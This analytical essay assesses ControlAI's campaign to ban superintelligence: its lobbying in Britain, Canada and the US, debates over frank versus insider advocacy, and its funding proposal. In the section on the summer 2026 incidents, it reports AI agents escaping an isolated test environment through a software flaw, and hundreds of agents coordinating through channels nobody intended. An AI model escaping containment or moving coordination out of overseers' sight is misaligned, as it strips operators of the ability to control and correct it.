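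The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in May 2005, achieved much more with much greater resources. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined its coalition. Eighteen months after the launch, the government announced a climate change bill, which became law in November 2008. At the same point in ControlAI's campaign, NC12 ended without a vote.

These campaigns also asked for different commitments. Signing a parliamentary motion, as the Big Ask's supporters did, is easy. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as "high", the same as backing Zero Hour's bill, although ControlAI's statement commits its signatories to much less. The comparison also can't show how many politicians would have called for AI regulation if ControlAI had never contacted them. Some probably would have, because AI was becoming more capable and more prominent throughout the campaign.

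### Symbolic support and costly support

In early 2026, Alfour wrote on the web forum LessWrong that the campaign's 112 supporters were evidence that directness works. A reader counted about 35 MPs among them and doubted that this was many in a House of 650. An unrelated motion about AI had 33 MPs' signatures on 3 February, so it may not be hard to find that many who dislike some aspect of the technology. The reader also searched for what five of the supporting MPs had said about AI. Lake had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found either nothing or only comments on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres' effect on the climate.

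Alfour replied that he had only been answering the specialists who had warned him to avoid the subject, not writing an impact report. He added that the critic had overlooked more than 150 briefings and the two debates in the House of Lords. The critic was not persuaded, because briefings measure effort rather than results and the Lords routinely debates several subjects a day.

Alfour is right about the specialists if they said what he reports. But the critic's search raises a problem for the plan, which relies on supporters speaking up. The search covered only five MPs, a tiny sample, and a systematic count of what all the signatories say in Parliament would be easy and much more informative.

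Another reader distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. The reader argued that information might be enough to get fake actions, but that real ones would require persuasion. Alfour asked for a more precise definition and said he wanted to build a sequence of public actions, each harder and more important than the last.

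Signing exposes a politician to some ridicule, while voting against their own party can end a ministerial career. No MP has yet had to take that second risk for ControlAI, because neither NC12 nor Sobel's bill has come to such a vote.

The bill and letter, which came months after this exchange, do show lawmakers moving up Alfour's sequence. More than 70 parliamentarians asked for a ban. If all of them were among the 93 Westminster supporters in May, about three-quarters of that group had moved from supporting regulation to supporting prohibition, but the proportion is lower if some signatories were new. Most signatories have still only signed, but Lake and Sobel have done far more. The critic had asked whether even one MP treated AI takeover as a top-five issue, and Sobel now arguably does.

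### Canada, Germany and the United States

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, or about 11 a month, compared with just over three meetings a month for each British adviser. According to lgonza, these meetings led to several hearings on the risks of superintelligence, and ControlAI has started a Canadian campaign for a ban. It has also begun briefing politicians in Germany, though lgonza gives no figures for those briefings.

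In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, over about nine months. That is about 3% of members and one office in six. Only part of this work has led to direct contact with lawmakers who can vote.

The largest legislative development in the United States is Sanders and Casar's September 2026 bill to ban superintelligence and its precursors. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to advance because it conflicted with the Trump administration's support for AI development and because Republicans controlled Congress.

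The evidence linking this bill to ControlAI is circumstantial. ControlAI was briefing congressional offices before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, and Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI said it was working with legislators abroad on bans similar to Sobel's. Both bills also target precursors. But *A Narrow Path* had been public since 2024, and other groups and writers were calling for a ban, so Sanders and Casar could have reached the same design without ControlAI's help. The link to the British bill is much clearer, because ControlAI wrote it.

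### The incidents of summer 2026

The strongest competing explanation for the autumn's activity is a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their operators' control. Narayan described them to Parliament on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced his bill. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reports that in one case an agent exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test environment, and in another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had intended them to use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute all reported incidents. Narayan said that existing security practices would almost certainly have prevented them, but warned that AI could become a significant danger if its abilities grew faster than the means of controlling it.

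The first 125 signatures, the Lords debates and NC12 all came before the incidents, so the incidents cannot explain them. By then ControlAI had also drafted a bill and shown it to the Prime Minister's office. But the incidents probably made it easier to find support for Sobel's bill. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) connected the British and American bills to fears of AI escaping human control, and Lake cited AI systems that had hacked companies and breached government systems. ControlAI was well placed to use that alarm because it already had a bill and a list of sympathetic politicians.

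The government's own measures follow the incidents more closely than they follow ControlAI's proposals. Its October amendment deals with AI security incidents. On 30 November, Burnham set out four principles for AI, none of which is a ban: human control at every level, openness from developers, independent checks on their safety work, and use of AI for good. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he attributed the announcement to a letter from the AI Security Institute and to conversations with leading AI companies and other leaders. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

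Prime ministers rarely credit pressure groups, so Burnham's account does not rule out an indirect contribution from ControlAI. The government had also begun to treat the subject seriously before the summer, with Narayan saying in a written answer of December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By then more than 100 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement. Burnham's government also brought AI policy into the Cabinet, which Sobel welcomed. ControlAI can reasonably claim that without it Parliament would probably not have had a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, but the case that the campaign caused ministers to act is much weaker.

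## The dispute over open campaigning and insider influence

In February 2026, Alfour used ControlAI's British results to criticise much of the AI safety field. Policy specialists had warned him against raising extinction, and some had recommended "current issues" instead. He had concluded that they were wrong, and he asked why so many people who fear extinction do other work instead of telling lawmakers about it. A programmer can join an AI company's safety team, a policy specialist can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction, and a philanthropist can fund both. Each choice is easy to defend by itself, but Alfour sees a pattern of avoidance, which he calls "the Spectre". He attributes it to fear, a taste for over-clever plans, and the field's friendships and financial ties with AI companies.

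Alfour makes an empirical claim, that lawmakers will listen to a plain account of the danger, and a moral claim, that it is dishonest to work on AI policy while believing in the danger and not saying so clearly. ControlAI's results bear only on the empirical claim, because a think tank that kept quiet about the danger could be dishonest even if speaking frankly failed to persuade lawmakers.

The British campaign shows that many lawmakers will meet about extinction and then sign a mild statement, but not that frankness accomplishes more than quiet work. One critic agreed that the specialists were wrong if they had told ControlAI to campaign on deepfakes, but thought the question was still open if they had recommended better testing and more support for Britain's AI Security Institute. Alfour expected readers to object that Britain may be unusual and that a signature isn't a law. He conceded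 that these were fair questions but told readers to consider why they thought of them first, though their motives don't affect whether the objections are correct.

### The case for quiet influence

AI safety advocates originally avoided publicity because they feared that public or political attention would set off a race to build superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. They worked through expert advice and government jobs instead. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency rules in the EU AI Act. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law.

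The institute did last, and Burnham credited a letter from it for his four principles. This is the best recent support for the insiders' case. Officials who test AI systems for the government can give a prime minister evidence that a campaign group doesn't have. But they did not get Burnham to support a ban.

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a popular campaign could damage this kind of work. Few people know the arguments about AI risk in detail, so the most visible activists would shape everyone's impression of the field, and opponents would blame careful researchers for the activists' mistakes. He also worries that a campaign would make existing public support easier to dismiss. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks public opposition mattered because it looked spontaneous.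 The moratorium's supporters could have dismissed that opposition if funded campaigners had organised it.

Leicht adds that useful policies change faster than a movement can. His example of a demand that would already be unworkable is a training threshold of around 10^25 operations, which ControlAI had proposed for its training licence six months earlier.

He was writing about movement-building in general, and some of his criticisms don't apply well to ControlAI. He says AI safety has no goal as simple and ambitious as Britain leaving the European Union, but a ban on superintelligence is such a goal. He expects other grievances about technology to take over a safety movement, but ControlAI tries to prevent this by campaigning only on extinction. His warning about manufactured support is harder to answer. ControlAI pays for advertisements that recruit people to email lawmakers, and a lawmaker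 who knows this may discount the emails. This problem becomes more serious as ControlAI raises more money.

### "Blank stares" in Washington

Jason Green-Lowe had tried to interest Congress in strong AI legislation as executive director of the Center for AI Policy. He wrote in 2025 that talking to congressional staff about a ban or pause on superintelligence research usually produced "blank stares" and a quick end to the meeting. Mandatory safety audits got a better reception, and offices invited his team back to meet more senior staff. Three offices accepted changes that he thought would make their bills safer. He agreed that a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce it, but he saw nothing his group could do to bring one about.

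The center lobbied openly on catastrophic risk, so it does not fit Alfour's picture of an evasive organisation. Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could be catastrophic, and ControlAI reports the same lack of awareness. Green-Lowe and Alfour disagree about what to ask for. An advocate can speak frankly about extinction and still request audits, so Green-Lowe's experience counts against demanding a ban but not against frankness.

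ControlAI's American briefings don't contradict Green-Lowe, whose team also had no trouble getting meetings and held 406 in under two years. Evidence that many offices supported a ban would count against him, but neither Miotti and colleagues nor lgonza report how many did. The Sanders and Casar bill is better evidence, because it shows that two members were willing to propose a ban by September 2026. That was after the summer's incidents, so Green-Lowe's account may have been accurate for 2025 but be out of date now.

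His own approach had not produced a law either. His team edited three bills, but none passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. The center was appealing for money to avoid closing within 30 days. Return invitations may also mean less than they seem to, as may ControlAI's meetings. An advocate who had tried policy work in Washington warned that a small minority of members hold most of the power, that the least influential are the easiest to meet, and that staff are good at appearing to listen.

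When a reader asked what might make a moratorium acceptable in Washington, Green-Lowe guessed that it would take protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War. He thought a smaller movement might be enough if there were credible evidence that Britain, the EU and China would all join the moratorium. ControlAI's work in other countries might therefore help its case in Washington. However, a commenter who wanted at least 90% of the group's growth to be in the United States doubted that Congress would follow foreign examples. He said most people on Capitol Hill regard even the EU AI Act with derision.

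### Whether a radical demand helps moderates

A campaign for a ban might make audits look extreme by association or moderate by comparison. Researchers call the effect of a movement's most radical groups on its moderates the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change.

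In the animal rights experiment, participants first read about a group whose goals and tactics the researchers varied. The group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals for food. Its members either marched peacefully or used tactics such as blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with blood. All participants then read the same description of a moderate group. Radical tactics by the first group raised average support for the moderate group slightly, from 5.01 to 5.25. In the climate experiment, support rose from about 69 to 73.

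Radical goals alone did not significantly change support for the moderate animal rights group. ControlAI also has a radical goal, but its tactics are emails, advertisements and meetings. If the result carries over, ControlAI will neither help nor hurt groups that seek audits. Radical goals did reduce support for the group that held them, from 4.46 to 2.53. ControlAI may lose less support because giving up superintelligence, unlike giving up meat, is not a sacrifice for most people.

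Other research on radical tactics has produced mixed results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that such tactics reduced support for climate policies and did not increase support for a moderate group. But surveys of 1,415 people in Britain, before and after Just Stop Oil's protests on the M25 motorway, linked greater awareness of the protesters to more support for Friends of the Earth. These studies all measured public opinion, and lawmakers may react differently.

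Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when people see the two as clearly separate, but he thinks common funders will make it hard for them to appear separate in AI safety. Activists outside ControlAI could also affect its reputation. Transformer reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat by a member of another group, Stop AI, and that PauseAI then issued a statement condemning violence.

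### Who meets ministers

Backbenchers' support may not influence the people who would negotiate a treaty. lgonza examined British disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 through the last quarter of 2025. AI companies and their allies had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, industry had 314 meetings, or about five a week, and ControlAI had none. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups combined had 28.

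The ratio of 530 to one is not a fair measure of influence. It compares more than 50 organisations with a single small one, and lgonza points out that ControlAI concentrated on Parliament while industry concentrated on ministers. Meeting companies is also part of a minister's job. The department's ratio of 8.7 industry voices to every other voice is more informative. But these figures leave out informal contacts and meetings with ministers' political advisers, so industry had more access than they show.

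These numbers help explain why advocates value jobs and contacts inside government. Backbenchers can press a minister to act, but a minister who hears from industry every working day will have many reasons not to. Miotti and colleagues recognise the gap and would spend more time on the executive branch if they had the money.

### The division-of-labour argument

Many readers who admired ControlAI's work rejected Alfour's attack on everyone else's. One argued that good physicists should study how AI systems work, good economists should study their effects, and good speakers should talk to politicians. Without the researchers, companies could tell lawmakers that nobody had yet looked for the danger. The same reader pointed out that Ben Lake's speech on superintelligence relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI systems. García Martínez's briefings use similar experiments,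 so ControlAI depends on the kind of work that Alfour dismisses.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case in an argument with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. Alexander supports campaigning for a pause, but sees it as one of several desperate strategies that might work. He objected to campaigners who try to sabotage the other strategies.

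In *The Three Filters*, ControlAI's Alex Amadori gives a reason to doubt that these strategies belong in the same portfolio. He expects countries and companies racing towards superintelligence to make AI only as safe as it must be for them to use it. Even with a technical solution, a government or a rival might seize the project and use it to rule everyone else, or the superpowers might go to war to stop each other. He also claims that all work on making AI do what people want makes it more powerful. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It made models better behaved but also far more capable. These are Amadori's personal views, which he says mostly overlap with ControlAI's.

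His example is good, but it doesn't cover every kind of safety work. Testing whether a model can hack a bank does much less to improve the model than training it on human feedback. And if Amadori is right about the race, technical work isn't enough without a treaty, but it could still be needed to get one and enforce it. He says other safety plans become much more feasible once countries have agreed to stop racing. Miotti and colleagues are also less hostile to other approaches than Alfour's essay suggests. If they had $500 million a year, they would like to fund groups that take different approaches, provided those groups are honest and open.

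### Honesty and the deepfake campaign

Alfour told his critic that he was writing mainly for people who value honesty for its own sake. He argued that if staff at the AI Security Institute are mainly worried about extinction, it was wrong for the institute to leave it out of its report on AI trends. Miotti and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a US senator asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether he had been thinking of jobs when he called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence. Altman did not correct the senator and went on to talk about employment.

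Letting a listener keep a false impression is misleading, but a report on a narrower subject, such as hacking, can be honest without estimating the chance of extinction. Other people say less about extinction because they think it less likely, or because they don't think a ban is the only solution. Alexander noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei hasn't said that only a pause can work, and Alexander thinks this is because Amodei doesn't believe it. Alfour's accusation is fair only against people who share his fears and hide them, and his essay offers little evidence of how many do.

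Another commenter in the same discussion called ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes misleading, saying it cherry-picked statistics and greatly exaggerated the problem. He also guessed that ControlAI's real motive was to slow down AI. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and said the full arguments were in an accompanying report. Miotti and colleagues call the campaign "a sincere effort" on a problem that they say needs legislation.

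The commenter offered no evidence of bad faith, and people can worry about both deepfakes and extinction. But ControlAI's leaders already feared extinction when they ran the campaign, and Alfour says they took on such short projects partly to get funding started. By the standard he now applies to others, that looks like a respectable reason to talk about something other than extinction. He more or less admits this when he writes that ControlAI knows the Spectre "from the inside". His criticism would be easier to accept if he gave other organisations the same benefit of the doubt.

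### Whether warnings could backfire

One critic of ControlAI's funding proposal, who blamed bad policy on opposed interests rather than ignorance, also thought that frank warnings could make things worse. Elon Musk, for example, helped found OpenAI after hearing that AI was dangerous. The critic argued that politicians' job is to seek power, so if campaigners convince them that superintelligence is possible, they will want it as a weapon.

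Amadori replied that entrepreneurs start companies and researchers do research, so the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic is little evidence of how democracies behave. Governments spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution if those people understand the danger. The critic answered that rivalry would still push leaders to race.

The critic's argument also applies to insiders, who spend their time informing the powerful too. He wanted a mass movement able to overrule politicians and companies. ControlAI also recruits the public, so the practical disagreement is over how far it should trust the lawmakers it briefs. Alerting lawmakers was also more dangerous when few had heard of superintelligence. As another commenter observed, many powerful people already know about AI, so new warnings can do less harm than Musk's conversion did.

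### What $50 million a year would buy

In April 2026, Miotti and colleagues proposed expanding the campaign to $50 million a year, though they said the right figure could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million. The money would pay for:

- about 18 people to brief Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months, and about six to approach state legislators;
- more than three times the current effort in Britain, and teams as large as today's British one in every other G7 country and at the EU;
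- $16 million of advertising, which they expect to produce around 2 billion views in the United States, ten times the current total;
- organisers for local groups, lawyers to draft bills, and staff to brief journalists and other public figures.

They think people must see a message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. At the low end of their estimates, each American adult would see the advertising about three times. They would therefore aim it at a smaller group, such as a tenth of adults, who would each see it about 30 times. This could win many supporters, but their theory requires awareness throughout society, which $50 million would not buy.

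ControlAI expects to add 1.8 million people to its mailing list of 180,000 within a year. About 2% of subscribers currently act when it asks them to contact a lawmaker. At that rate, 2 million subscribers would send 40,000 messages per appeal, or about 90 for each US House district if all the subscribers lived in the United States and were spread evenly across districts.

ControlAI expects support to compound because each lawmaker who signs makes it easier for colleagues to sign, success in one country helps campaigners in the next, and staff improve the briefing every week. Canada is its main evidence that new staff can repeat the British results. ControlAI's only employee there had no policy experience but held more meetings with lawmakers in one month than any other lobbyist did. Opposition can grow too. When a reader raised this, ControlAI staff replied that AI companies were already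 spending hundreds of millions of dollars on lobbying and would not change much in response to a better-funded ControlAI.

ControlAI also needs to know whether its supporters are doing anything, so it counts the public statements lawmakers make about extinction or preventing superintelligence after a briefing. By spring 2026 it had recorded 21 such statements in Britain, compared with about 120 signatures. Statements are a more demanding measure than signatures and more useful to donors.

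The estimate of a 10% chance of a ban attracted the most criticism. The online post originally had it in its title, although a footnote said that the probabilities came "mostly by gut feeling". One reader asked why $500 million would give a 30% chance rather than 3% or 0.3%. Amadori explained that two of the authors had guessed separately and reached similar numbers. He had considered the main barriers one by one but did not multiply the probabilities, because adding more steps can push any such estimate towards zero. The authors then changed the title.

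Agreement between two colleagues who share a plan and a worldview is weak support for a number. The multiplication is also worth doing, because the authors list only six barriers:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture as it grows.
2. Its cost estimates hold.
3. It keeps raising money.
4. Superintelligence becomes one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
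5. Governments act on the right understanding of the danger.
6. The major powers join a ban, or a coalition becomes strong enough to deter those that don't.

For the whole plan to have a 10% chance of success, its six steps would need to average about a 68% chance each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. If the last step has a 20% chance, the other five would need about 87% each. Those odds seem far too optimistic for a campaign that has yet to win a vote on a law.

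A donor who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone might still consider a 1% chance of a ban worth $50 million a year. But the donor would also have to estimate what the money could achieve at a testing organisation or a group lobbying for audits, and gut feeling is no more reliable for that than for the odds of a ban.
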